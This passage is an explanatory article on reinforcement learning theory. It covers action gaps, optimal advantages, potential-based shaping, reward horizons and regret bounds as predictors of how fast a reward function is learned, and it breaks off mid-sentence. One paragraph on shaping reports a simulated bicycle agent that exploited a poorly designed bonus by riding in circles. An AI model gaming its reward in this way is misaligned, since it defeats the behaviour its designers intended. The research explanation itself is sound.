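# Action gaps and optimal advantages as predictors of how fast a reward function can be learned

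## What is an action gap, and what would it say about a reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, computed by a function that a human designer writes. The designer usually has a behaviour in mind, such as a robot taking the shortest route to its charging station. Many reward functions make that behaviour the best one, but the learner may need far more experience to find it with some of them than with others. The *action gap* is how much better the best action in a situation is than the second best. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman proposed using it, together with a measure of how far ahead a learner has to look, to distinguish reward functions that lead to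 fast learning from those that lead to slow learning.

### Values, advantages and Q-learning

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the target policy is the one the designer wants the reward to make optimal.

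Learning speed matters only among rewards that meet that last condition, and many sensible-looking rewards don't. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) drew 1,000 random rewards for a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava cell, always ranking lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal. For 90.5% of these rewards, the resulting policy was strictly worse than some other policy, which reached the goal at least as soon and the lava no sooner.

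The state value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage of the action is Q(s,a) − V(s). Under an optimal policy, the best action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative advantage.

A learner does not know the transition probabilities and has to estimate these values from experience. The simplest well-understood way of doing so is Q-learning, for which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved convergence. In its tabular form the learner keeps one number for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, it changes a single entry:

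Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves from its old value towards the new estimate in the square brackets. That estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest entry in the next state. The learner commonly chooses actions by an ε-greedy rule. It takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and a random action with a small probability ε, so that it keeps trying every action.

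For any bounded reward function, good or bad, the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal action values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so it leaves open how fast a particular reward function can be learned.

The learner can behave correctly even if its table of action values is wrong. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, pointed out that nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on the differences between the entries for one state. Under these rules, if every entry for a state is too high by 50, the learner acts as it would with the true values.

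### The gap in a three-cell corridor

The action gap of a state is the optimal value of its best action minus the optimal value of its second-best action, which equals the size of the second-best action's advantage. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the term for problems with two actions and noted that the greedy choice in a state is right once the errors in its action-value estimates are smaller than half the gap. Under a given reward function, each state has its own gap. When a single number is used for the whole reward, it is the smallest of these gaps, so it is zero if two actions tie for best in any state.

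As an example, an agent moves through a corridor of three cells, A, B and the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can move left or right, but moving left in A leaves it in A. The agent receives a cell's reward when it acts in that cell, and the episode ends once it has received the goal's reward. The target policy is to move right in A and B.

Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and the other cells give 0. The goal is one step from B, so going right from B is worth 0.9. It is two steps from A, so going right from A is worth 0.81. Going left from either cell uses a step and leaves the agent in A, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Now suppose that A and B each give a reward of −1 per step and the goal gives 0. Going right is then worth −1 from B and −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 from A, and going left from either cell is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) = −2.71.

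| | Reward of 1 at the goal | Cost of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| A: right | 0.81 | −1.9 |
| A: left | 0.729 | −2.71 |
| **Gap in A** | **0.081** | **0.81** |
| B: right | 0.9 | −1 |
| B: left | 0.729 | −2.71 |
| **Gap in B** | **0.171** | **1.71** |

The policy is the same, but the gaps are ten times larger. Under both rewards, the gap is smaller in A, which is farther from the goal, and it shrinks quickly as the corridor grows. In an end cell n steps from a goal with a reward of 1, the gap is 0.1 × 0.9^n, or about 0.0005 at fifty steps.

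With the goal reward, Q-learning is slow because value spreads back from the goal by at most one state per episode. Suppose the table starts at zero and α is 0.5. In the first episode, every entry stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal, whose own entry then rises to 0.5. In the second, the step from B into the goal raises the entry for going right in B to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The entry for going right in A can't rise above zero until the third episode, when it increases to about 0.101. Until then, the two actions in A are tied and the agent chooses between them at random. With the step cost, by contrast, the first move changes an entry in A.

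The factor of ten is somewhat suspect, though, because a gap is measured in units of reward, and a designer can enlarge it simply by using bigger numbers. If the reward at the goal were 10 instead of 1, the gaps would be 0.81 and 1.71, the same as those of the step cost. But a Q-learner starting from a table of zeros would learn no faster, because all its entries would be ten times larger and all its choices the same. Comparing gaps therefore makes sense only when the size of the rewards is limited, and Sowerby and colleagues restrict the reward of every state to the range from −1 to 1. Both corridor rewards respect that limit, but each value in the right-hand column of the table is still ten times its neighbour on the left, minus 10. The scale makes no difference to such a learner, so if it learns faster from the step cost here, the cause has to be the subtracted 10, which changes where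 the starting table stands relative to the true values.

### Shaping changes the reward and leaves the gap alone

The best-known way to alter a reward without altering the behaviour it makes optimal is potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

F(s,s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition preserves the optimal policies for any potential, and that multiplying the reward by a positive constant does too. They also showed that any other change to the reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task.

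A bonus that isn't derived from a potential can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded for driving towards a goal but did not punish for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the bonus on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal. If the bonus were derived from a potential, the agent would lose while driving away whatever it gained while driving towards the goal.

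The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal action values, Q*(s,a) = E[r + γ max_b Q*(s′,b)]. We subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) to the reward inside the expectation and subtract the same amount from the value of the next state. This gives the Bellman equation for the reward r + F, whose solution is Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions and the action gap don't change.

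In the corridor where each step has a reward of −1, let the potential be minus the number of steps still to go, which is −2 in A, −1 in B and 0 at the goal. After shaping, the immediate reward in A is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 0.1 for going right and −1 + 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = −0.8 for going left. In B the immediate rewards are 0 and −1.8. The optimal action values become 0.1 and −0.71 in A and 0 and −1.71 in B, so the gaps are still 0.81 and 1.71. But a learner can now tell the two actions in a cell apart by their immediate rewards alone, whereas before shaping both rewards were −1 and it had to look further ahead.

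Designers use shaping because it can greatly speed up learning, though Wiewiora calls it a precarious tool. Wiewiora also proved that, for Q-learning, shaping is equivalent to a choice of initial values. Shaping does not change the action gap, so a score based on the gap alone would be the same for every shaped version of a reward. That includes the version that uses the optimal state values as the potential, which Klassen says would make learning easy. The score also needs to measure how early the difference between actions appears.

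### The hypothesis and a yardstick for it

Sowerby and colleagues supply that ingredient with a quantity they call the subjective discount. The task sets the objective discount, which is the discount factor the learner trains with. The subjective discount is a property of the reward. It is the smallest discount factor such that the reward makes the target policy optimal at that value and at every value up to the objective discount. If it is low, even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly. Sowerby and colleagues hypothesize that, among rewards with the same target policy, agents learn that policy faster from those with large action gaps and small subjective discounts. This needs testing, because *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already found that neither small action gaps nor small relative gaps explain why learners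 do badly with low discount factors.

A designer can calculate the gap and the subjective discount from the task and the reward, without training a learner. Training a learner on each candidate reward to see which is learned fastest takes many runs per candidate, because learning is noisy, and the results also depend on the learning rate, the exploration rule and the starting table. Because the gap and the subjective discount are explicit quantities, the designer can also search directly for the reward that does best on them.

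Calculating the score requires the transition probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues call the method impractical for that reason. Anyone who has those probabilities can also compute the optimal policy by dynamic programming, without a learner. The score therefore seems most useful for research. Applying it to small tasks where everything is known may produce rules of thumb, such as giving a penalty for each step rather than a reward at the goal, that designers can use in tasks where little is known.

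Testing the hypothesis also requires a measure of learning speed that works across different reward functions. Most reinforcement learning experiments plot the reward a learner collects against the amount of training, but these totals can't be compared when the reward functions differ. Without discounting, an agent that walks straight from A to the goal collects 1 under the goal reward, −2 under the step cost and 0.1 under the shaped step cost. An agent that wanders for a hundred steps before reaching the goal also collects 1 under the goal reward, so that total doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad.

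One remedy is to train learners on the candidate rewards and grade them all on a fixed one. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) does this, measuring every learner by the expected amount of the task's original reward that it earns per episode. This works when the task has an original reward. If the designer starts with only a target policy, a more direct measure is to count the training steps at which the learner's preferred action, the one with the highest entry in its table for the current state, matches the target policy. The faster learner is the one that accumulates these matches sooner. Comparing the preferred action rather than the action taken keeps the random moves of the ε-greedy rule from counting as mistakes.

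This count treats all errors alike, whether they delay the agent by one step or send it into lava. It also samples only the states the learner visits, so a learner stuck in a corner would still score well if it had learned the right move there but unlucky transitions kept it from making much progress. At the start of training, when all the entries for a state are equal, the score depends on how the experimenter breaks ties.

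## Why should a larger action gap speed learning?

A learner only needs to rank the best action first, so a larger action gap leaves more room for error in its estimates. How much this speeds learning depends on the learner. In one standard calculation, a gap ten times as large saves 45 rounds of computation, and in another it cuts the number of samples by a factor of a hundred.

### Room for error

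Let g be the gap in a state s, a* the best action there and b any other action. Suppose every estimate Q̂ in that state lies less than g/2 from the true value Q*. Then

Q̂(s,a*) > Q*(s,a*) − g/2 ≥ Q*(s,b) + g/2 > Q̂(s,b),

because the true values of a* and b differ by at least g. The greedy choice is therefore right, and if all errors in the table are below half the smallest gap, the whole greedy policy is optimal. No larger fraction than a half would do. If the estimate for a* is too low by g/2 and the estimate for the runner-up is too high by g/2, the two tie. The condition is stricter than it has to be, though, since an error that all the actions in a state share does no harm.

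Value iteration is a simple setting in which to see what a larger gap is worth. It computes the optimal action values of a task with known rewards and transition probabilities, in sweeps that replace every entry of the table with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted highest entry of the next state. If two tables differ by at most some amount, their highest entries in any state differ by at most that amount too, and the update multiplies the difference by γ. One of the two tables can be the true one, which the update leaves as it is. Each sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less, a property that Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir (2026), in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data*, state for much more general state and action spaces. If the largest error is E at the start, it is at most γ^k E after k sweeps, and it drops below half the gap once

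k > ln(2E/g) / ln(1/γ).

With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so a table of zeros starts with an error of at most 20. The formula then gives 131 sweeps for a gap of 0.05 and 86 for a gap of 0.5. Because the number of sweeps depends on the logarithm of the gap, any tenfold increase in the gap saves about 45 sweeps at this discount factor. The discount factor matters more. Raising it to 0.99, with the same initial error and a gap of 0.05, increases the count to 666.

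Haußmann and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't use gaps, under which the greedy policy's average loss after K exact sweeps is at most 4γ^K E/(1 − γ). In the example with a gap of 0.05, this bound still allows a loss of about 1.9 after 131 sweeps, when the policy is already optimal. Farahmand observed the same effect in a random walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, where the largest error in the action values fell as γ^k, while the loss of the greedy policy fell roughly as γ^(1.85k). At these rates, the error takes 45 sweeps to shrink tenfold and the loss takes 24.

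### Telling two actions apart by sampling

Value iteration works with exact expectations. A learner that has to estimate them from experience also faces noise, and here the gap matters far more. Suppose the learner averages n independent samples of the value of each of two actions, and each sample has standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has standard deviation σ√(2/n). For the gap to be twice that size, which puts the actions in the right order about 98% of the time if the averages are roughly normal, the learner needs

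n = 8σ²/g²

samples of each action. With σ = 1, that is 3,200 samples for a gap of 0.05 and 32 for a gap of 0.5. The larger gap saves about a third of the sweeps in value iteration but 99% of the samples here.

Q-learning with a constant learning rate α never averages the noise away, because recent samples always count most. If the targets for a Q-table entry vary independently around a fixed mean with standard deviation σ, the entry keeps fluctuating with standard deviation σ√(α/(2 − α)). For α = 0.1 and σ = 1, that is 0.23, and the difference between two entries has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the learner keeps sampling both actions, it prefers the wrong one about 44% of the time with a gap of 0.05 and about 6% of the time with a gap of 0.5. More training doesn't reduce the 44% error rate unless the learning rate falls.

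This argument depends on noise. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, σ is zero once the values of the next states have settled. Trying each action once is then enough to rank the actions, whatever the gap.

### Regret bounds for tabular learners

In Q-learning, the learner's actions determine which samples it gets, and the values it learns from are themselves estimates, so the simple count above doesn't apply directly. The theory of regret deals with both complications. Regret is the total value a learner loses while learning. It equals the optimal value of the starting state minus the value of the policy the learner followed, summed over all episodes.

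Yang, Yang and Du (2020), in *Q-learning with Logarithmic Regret*, proved the first bound for a form of Q-learning in which regret grows only with the logarithm of the training time. The task has S states and A actions, every episode lasts exactly H steps, and rewards are deterministic and lie between 0 and 1. Transitions can be random and can differ from one step of the episode to the next. The learner keeps an entry for every state, action and step, and it starts each entry at H, the highest value possible. At the t-th visit it adds a bonus proportional to √(H³/t), up to a logarithmic factor, to the update target. It always takes the action with the highest entry, so the bonus draws it towards actions it has rarely tried. After T steps in total, its expected regret is at most a constant times

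(H⁶ S A / Δmin) · log(SAT),

where Δmin is the smallest gap that isn't zero. Earlier work had shown only that the regret of this algorithm grows no faster than about the square root of T. The designer doesn't have to tell the algorithm how large Δmin is.

The gap ends up in the denominator for the same reason as in sampling. The bonus for an action shrinks below the action's gap g only after a number of visits proportional to 1/g². Until then the action can look best, and the learner loses g in value each time it takes it, so the total loss is proportional to g × 1/g² = 1/g. A designer with a target policy cares more about the number of wrong actions than about lost value. Since every wrong action loses at least Δmin, we can bound that number by dividing the regret by Δmin, which gives a bound proportional to 1/Δmin².

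Such a designer also has to check for ties. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) notes that most work of this kind defines the minimum gap over positive gaps only, which leaves out ties. If the target action ties with another, a learner can settle on the other action and have zero regret without learning the target behaviour.

The bound is also very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a gap of 0.1, the expression comes to 4 billion even without the constant and the logarithm. Regret can't exceed 10 per episode, so for the first 400 million episodes the bound is no tighter than this limit. It is better evidence for how regret depends on the gap than for how long training takes.

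Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026) analysed a version of Q-learning whose bonus reflects how much the values of the next states vary, in *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning*. In their bound, each suboptimal action contributes a term proportional to a variance divided by its own gap, so a clearly bad action adds little to the bound even if another action in the task has a tiny gap. The optimal actions add a term that still depends on the smallest gap at each step. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the bound grows only as 1/Δmin^(1/3). Shrinking the gap a thousandfold then multiplies the bound by ten, whereas a bound proportional to 1/Δmin would grow a thousandfold. How much a designer gains from a larger gap therefore depends on how noisy the task is, which a score based on the gap alone does not measure.

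Both algorithms add a bonus, whereas most reward experiments use plain Q-learning, which has none. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give the first regret bounds for plain Q-learning in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. One of the two exploration methods they study is Boltzmann exploration, in which the learner picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). A lower temperature λ makes it favour actions with high Q-values more strongly. In their analysis, λ falls as 1/(b log n) after n steps, and the regret after N steps includes a term of order N^(1 − b·gap/2), so a larger gap makes this term grow more slowly. However, b has to stay below (1 − γ)/(8Rmax), where Rmax is the largest reward, or the learner stops exploring too soon.

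Under that limit, the gap can do little to improve the bound. For a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a gap of 0.5, the best exponent the bound allows is about 0.997, so N would have to grow by a factor of more than 2^300 to halve the bound on the average regret per step. For a smoothed version of ε-greedy exploration, Singh and colleagues get an exponent close to 0.9 that doesn't depend on the gap, and halving the bound on the average takes only about a thousand times as many steps. The gap may still affect how fast ε-greedy learners learn, since a bound can be too coarse to show a real effect. But this theory doesn't establish that a larger gap helps them, and they are the kind of learner researchers most often use to compare reward functions.

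### Small gaps make mistakes likelier and cheaper

A single tiny gap makes the bounds of Yang and colleagues very large, even if every other state has an obvious best action. Farahmand used a milder description of the task, which asks how common small gaps are. For two actions, the assumption is that constants c and ζ ≥ 0 exist such that, for every t > 0,

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ζ,

where the probability is over the states that the optimal policy visits in the long run. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the condition holds with c = 1 and ζ = 1. A larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer.

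The condition leads to a bound on the loss. Suppose the largest error in the table is ε. By the half-gap argument, the greedy policy can be wrong only in states with a gap of at most 2ε. These make up at most a fraction c(2ε)^ζ of the states the optimal policy visits, and a wrong choice in one loses at most 2ε. The expected loss from a single decision is therefore at most c(2ε)^(1+ζ). Farahmand bounds the loss over a whole run by multiplying this by a factor for how much more often a flawed policy might visit those states, now and later. Halving the error divides the bound by four if the gaps are evenly spread (ζ = 1), but only by two if ζ = 0, which amounts to assuming nothing about the gaps.

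*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) explains the trade-off behind this result. A larger gap in a state makes the learner less likely to confuse the two actions, but it loses more when it does. The paper's method for learning policies trains a classifier to pick the best action in each state and weights each error by the gap there, because weighting all errors equally can produce surprisingly bad policies.

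With continuous actions, such as a price or a steering angle, there is usually no gap, because actions arbitrarily close to the best one are almost as good. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, instead use the rate at which value falls off around the best action. They also measure how smoothly the estimation error varies across actions, since an error that shifts neighbouring actions alike barely changes which action looks best. If the value falls off quadratically, the error is smooth enough, and the fall-off is weak in few states, then the policy's loss shrinks roughly as 1/n with n samples, while the error in the values shrinks only as 1/√n.

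Mistakes in small-gap states lose the learner little reward, but this is not much help in reward design, because the designer chose the reward as a means to get a certain behaviour. In the three-cell corridor, going left in A loses the learner ten times as much reward under the step cost as under the goal reward, yet the robot makes the same detour. If success means matching the target policy, a small gap makes mistakes more likely without making them less serious.

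### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of picking the action with the highest value. The natural policy gradient, which several popular algorithms build on, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)) at each iteration, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here η is the step size and Q(s,a) is the action's value under the current policy. If one action's value is higher than another's by g, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(ηg) per iteration.

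In a task with a single state, the values of two actions always differ by the gap g, so if the policy starts out uniform, the probability of the worse action relative to the better one is exactly exp(−ηgK) after K iterations. With η = 1, getting this ratio below 1% takes 93 iterations for a gap of 0.05 and 10 for a gap of 0.5. Even without noise, the time is proportional to 1/g, whereas in value iteration it depended only on the logarithm of the gap. The difference arises because value iteration switches to a better action as soon as it identifies one, while the policy gradient shifts towards it gradually.

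Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2021), in *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm*, extended this to tasks with many states. They define the gap Δ by the optimal advantage function, as the size of the smallest advantage among the suboptimal actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, exact action values and a constant step size, they show that the loss after K iterations is at most

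exp(−(K − κ)(1 − 1/λ)ηΔ) / (1 − γ)², with κ = (λ/Δ)·(ln A/η + 1/(1 − γ)²),

where A is the number of actions and λ here is any number above 1. Up to iteration κ the bound tells us nothing, and after that it falls geometrically at a rate set by ηΔ. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, η = 1 and λ = 2, κ is about 406 for a gap of 0.5 and about 4,055 for a gap of 0.05. From then on, a tenfold reduction takes 9 iterations with the larger gap and 92 with the smaller. They also prove a lower bound for tasks with one state that shrinks as exp(−ηΔK), so there the dependence on the gap is real and can't come from a loose proof.

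This result is the closest the theory comes to supporting a score based on optimal advantages, but it depends on two choices unrelated to the reward. One is the constant step size. As the step size grows, the method approaches policy iteration, which moves all the probability to the best action at once. Khodadadian and colleagues use this in a variant with adaptive step sizes, whose error falls geometrically from the start. *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization* (Alfano and Rebeschini, 2022) proves a geometric rate for step sizes that increase geometrically.

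The effect of the action gap also depends on how success is measured. In the single-state task, the better action has the highest probability after one iteration, however small the gap is. Counting how often the preferred action matches the target would therefore show no difference between gaps of 0.05 and 0.5, although the loss takes about ten times as long to disappear with the smaller gap.

### From the theorems to a choice of reward

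These results compare the gap with an initial error, an amount of noise, a temperature or a step size. Enlarging the gap by scaling up the rewards often doesn't speed learning, because the other quantity grows by the same factor.

| What the gap competes with | Effect of multiplying the reward by 10 |
|---|---|
| Initial error of a table of zeros | The error also grows tenfold, so the number of sweeps stays the same |
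| Noise from random transitions | The noise also grows tenfold, so the number of samples stays the same |
| Noise of a fixed size added to each reward, as from a faulty sensor | The number of samples falls by a factor of 100 |
| A fixed temperature in Boltzmann exploration | The same as dividing the temperature by 10 |
| A fixed step size in the natural policy gradient | The same as multiplying the step size by 10 |

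In the last two rows, rescaling the reward does produce a different learner, but the designer could have produced the same one by changing a setting instead. Singh and colleagues' bound for Boltzmann exploration already corrects for scale. Its limit on b shrinks as the largest reward grows, so the best exponent depends only on (1 − γ)·gap/Rmax, which rescaling doesn't change. Scale also matters when the table starts at a fixed number other than zero, because the same initial values can be optimistic for one version of a reward and pessimistic for another.

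Sowerby and colleagues prevent this kind of inflation by fixing the range of rewards, but that doesn't make all rewards within the range comparable. In the corridor, the step cost has the larger gap because it uses the permitted range at every step, whereas the goal reward uses it once.

Even when two rewards are on the same scale, we can't tell which will be learned sooner from upper bounds on learning time, because the reward with the higher bound may be learned just as fast. Value iteration in the corridor is small enough to check by hand. Starting from values of zero, the table compares the number of sweeps that is guaranteed to be enough by the half-gap argument with the number actually needed for the greedy policy to match the target policy.

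| Reward | Smallest gap | Largest initial error | Sweeps guaranteed to suffice | Sweeps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.081 | 1 | 31 | 3 |
| Cost of 1 per step | 0.81 | 2.71 | 19 | 3 |
| Cost of 1 per step, shaped | 0.81 | 1.71 | 14 | 1 |

The goal reward and the step cost both need three sweeps, even though their action gaps differ tenfold, because under both rewards the two actions in A tie until information from the goal reaches A. The shaped step cost has the same gap as the unshaped one but needs only one sweep.

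Lower bounds don't show that a larger gap speeds learning on a particular task either. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) proves that no learner can avoid an expected regret of order dH³ log K/Δmin after K episodes in linear tasks, in which d known features describe each state and action. The proof constructs pairs of tasks where an action is optimal in one and suboptimal in the other, so a learner must incur regret to find out which one it faces. This shows that some tasks with a given gap are this hard. It doesn't imply that, when a designer chooses between rewards for one particular task, the reward with the smaller gap makes that task one of the hard ones.

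Sampling noise can't explain the shaped reward's advantage in the corridor either, because nothing there is random. Nor would it explain the advantage in a noisy task once the values have settled, because shaping then lowers every update target in a state s by the same number, Φ(s), which leaves the targets exactly as noisy as before. The gap is unchanged too. The shaped reward saves the two sweeps because the difference between the actions appears in the immediate reward.

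## Why should it help if the advantage shows early?

If value iteration starts with a table of zeros, H sweeps compute the best total an agent can get from its next H rewards. The number of sweeps needed in the corridor (one with shaping, three without) is therefore the number of rewards a planner has to add up to identify the best first action. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call this number the *reward horizon* and argue that shaping speeds learning by shortening it.

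### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong study tasks in which every episode starts in the same state and has a maximum number of actions. They construct smaller problems from such a task, in which the agent starts in some state s and takes only H actions. The task has a reward horizon of H if solving these H-step problems reveals the best first action for the whole task, with a small chance of failure, and a learner can solve them with a limited amount of experience.

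Both conditions apply only to the *critical region*, the states an agent can reach by following the optimal policy. This region can be a small part of the task. In a square grid of 10,000 cells, a shortest path between opposite corners visits only 199.

Laud and DeJong express the condition on experience through the *variance-mean ratio*,

√(σ*² + σc²) / (μ* − μc),

where μ* and σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the total reward from the best H-step policy, and μc and σc are those of a competing policy. The ratio has to stay below some limit for every competitor in every H-step problem. The number of samples needed to tell two policies apart is proportional to its square. For two equally noisy actions, the earlier formula n = 8σ²/g² is exactly four times the squared ratio, so the theory of the reward horizon contains the action gap as well.

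A short horizon usually lowers the ratio too, because a sum of fewer rewards is less noisy. If every reward carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the discounted total over an endless run has a variance of about 10. Comparing two actions by their totals then takes about ten times as many samples as comparing them by their immediate rewards, if the gap is the same.

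The ratio is too strict because it also compares the best policy with policies that start with the right action and differ only later. If one of these is almost as good as the best policy, the ratio is huge, even if the right first action is easy to find. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the ratio with a tolerance ε, requiring any action within ε of the best in the H-step problem to be within 2ε of the best in the whole task.

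The tolerance can hide states with small gaps, which is a drawback for a designer with a target policy. Under the goal reward, the gap in cell A of the corridor is 0.081. With ε = 0.05, either action in A is good enough, and the reward horizon drops from three to two. But an agent that goes left in A every time never reaches the goal and loses the full 0.81. To guard against such repeated losses, Laud's analysis allows each state only a small fraction of the total error.

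### An algorithm that looks no further than the horizon

To show that a short horizon makes a task easy, Laud and DeJong built HORIZON_LEARN, an algorithm that exploits it. The designer has to supply the reward horizon H, and the algorithm then works as follows.

1. It starts with a random policy and treats every state as unknown.
2. In an unknown state, it tries out an H-step policy that it hasn't yet sampled often enough from there.
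3. Once it has sampled all the H-step policies from a state often enough, it picks the one with the highest average total, adopts that policy's first action for the state and marks the state as known.
4. In a known state, it takes the action it has adopted.
5. It stops after enough successive episodes have passed through known states only.

Once the agent has learned good actions for the early states, it reaches the later states of the critical region more often and can learn good actions there too. It never has to learn what to do outside that region. In Laud and DeJong's bound, the number of episodes grows slightly faster than the size of the critical region, and with the inverse of the probability of reaching the least likely state that matters. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of states.

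The bound grows exponentially with the reward horizon H, because the algorithm tries every H-step policy. With four actions and deterministic moves, there are 4 policies for H = 1, 1,024 for H = 5 and about a million for H = 10. If moves are random, the bound is too low. Laud and DeJong count k^(H−1) · m^H policies for m actions that can each lead to k states, but a policy has to specify an action for every state the agent might reach. In a grid where each of four moves can end in three different cells, there are 4 × 4³ = 256 two-step policies, while the formula gives 48. The formula is right for H = 1, so the error understates the benefit of a horizon of one.

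However, the exponential growth comes partly from the algorithm. Laud points out that an agent in a grid with four directions can reach at most 2H² + 2H + 1 cells within H moves, which is 221 cells for H = 10. A learner that collected information about states instead of whole policies could often avoid the exponential growth.

The bound also doesn't carry over to Q-learning. HORIZON_LEARN compares totals of exactly H rewards and ignores later ones. A Q-learner isn't given H, and each of its updates adds the table's estimate of the next state's value to the immediate reward. Errors in that estimate can outweigh a clear difference between immediate rewards. An ε-greedy learner also keeps visiting states that don't matter. Laud and DeJong concede that the reward horizon's effect on conventional algorithms is hard to analyse, so they tested Q-learning by experiment.

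### The gap after h steps

Devidze uses the *h-step gap* to measure how clearly the target action stands out when looking h steps ahead. This is finer than the reward horizon, which is a single whole number. Let Q_h(s,a) be the expected discounted total of the immediate reward and the next h rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the target policy. The h-step gap of action a is Q_h for the target action minus Q_h for a. At h = 0 it compares only immediate rewards, which corresponds to a reward horizon of one.

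The table below shows the h-step gap between going right and going left in cell A of the corridor. The last row shows a reward derived in the next part.

| Reward | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Cost of 1 per step | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Step cost, shaped with the steps to go | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Step cost, shaped with the optimal values | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

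With the goal reward, the gap at h = 2 is ten times its final size, because the direct route has reached the goal by then and the detour takes one more step. A large gap at small h therefore doesn't guarantee a large action gap.

A positive h-step gap also doesn't guarantee that a short-sighted agent will choose well, because the calculation assumes the agent follows the target policy after its first action. Suppose a wrong action leads to a state where the agent can take a small reward and suffer a large penalty later. The target policy would skip the small reward, so it doesn't count towards the h-step gap, but an agent that looks only two rewards ahead would take it. The reward horizon does account for such rewards, because it is based on the best plan for the H steps.

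### Turning the reward into the optimal advantage

Shaping can make the whole action gap visible in the immediate reward. The designer uses the optimal state values of the original task as the potential, Φ(s) = V*(s), and averages over the possible next states. The shaped reward is then

r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

because the first two terms together are the definition of Q*(s,a). So the new reward for each action is its optimal advantage in the original task. In the corridor with the step cost, going right earns 0 in both cells, while going left earns −0.81 in A and −1.71 in B.

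Under this reward, the best action in every state earns 0 and all worse actions earn less. The highest total an agent can earn is therefore 0, which it gets by acting optimally, so the value of every state is 0. If it takes action a first and acts optimally from then on, it receives Q*(s,a) − V*(s) followed by zeros. The total is the same however many rewards we count, so the h-step gap equals the full gap for every h, as Devidze proves. The discount factor doesn't change the total either, because all the later rewards are 0.

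This reward makes the task almost trivial for a Q-learner whose table starts at zero. The entry for an optimal action stays at zero, because both its reward and the highest entry in the next state are zero. The first time the learner tries a worse action, that action's entry becomes negative, and the learner never prefers it again. With 100 states and four actions, it can make at most 300 wrong choices apart from its random exploratory moves. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the gap, the learning rate or the randomness of the transitions.

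Laud arrived at nearly the same reward from the theory of the reward horizon. The shaping term in that account is the *opportunity value* of a transition, γV*(s′) − V*(s). There is also a scaled version, which for any constant k > 0 adds

k(γV*(s′) − V*(s)) + (k − 1)·r

to the original reward r. The total reward is then k(r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)), which on average is k times the optimal advantage. Over a path of n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the values of all the states in between cancel, and the discounted rewards add up to

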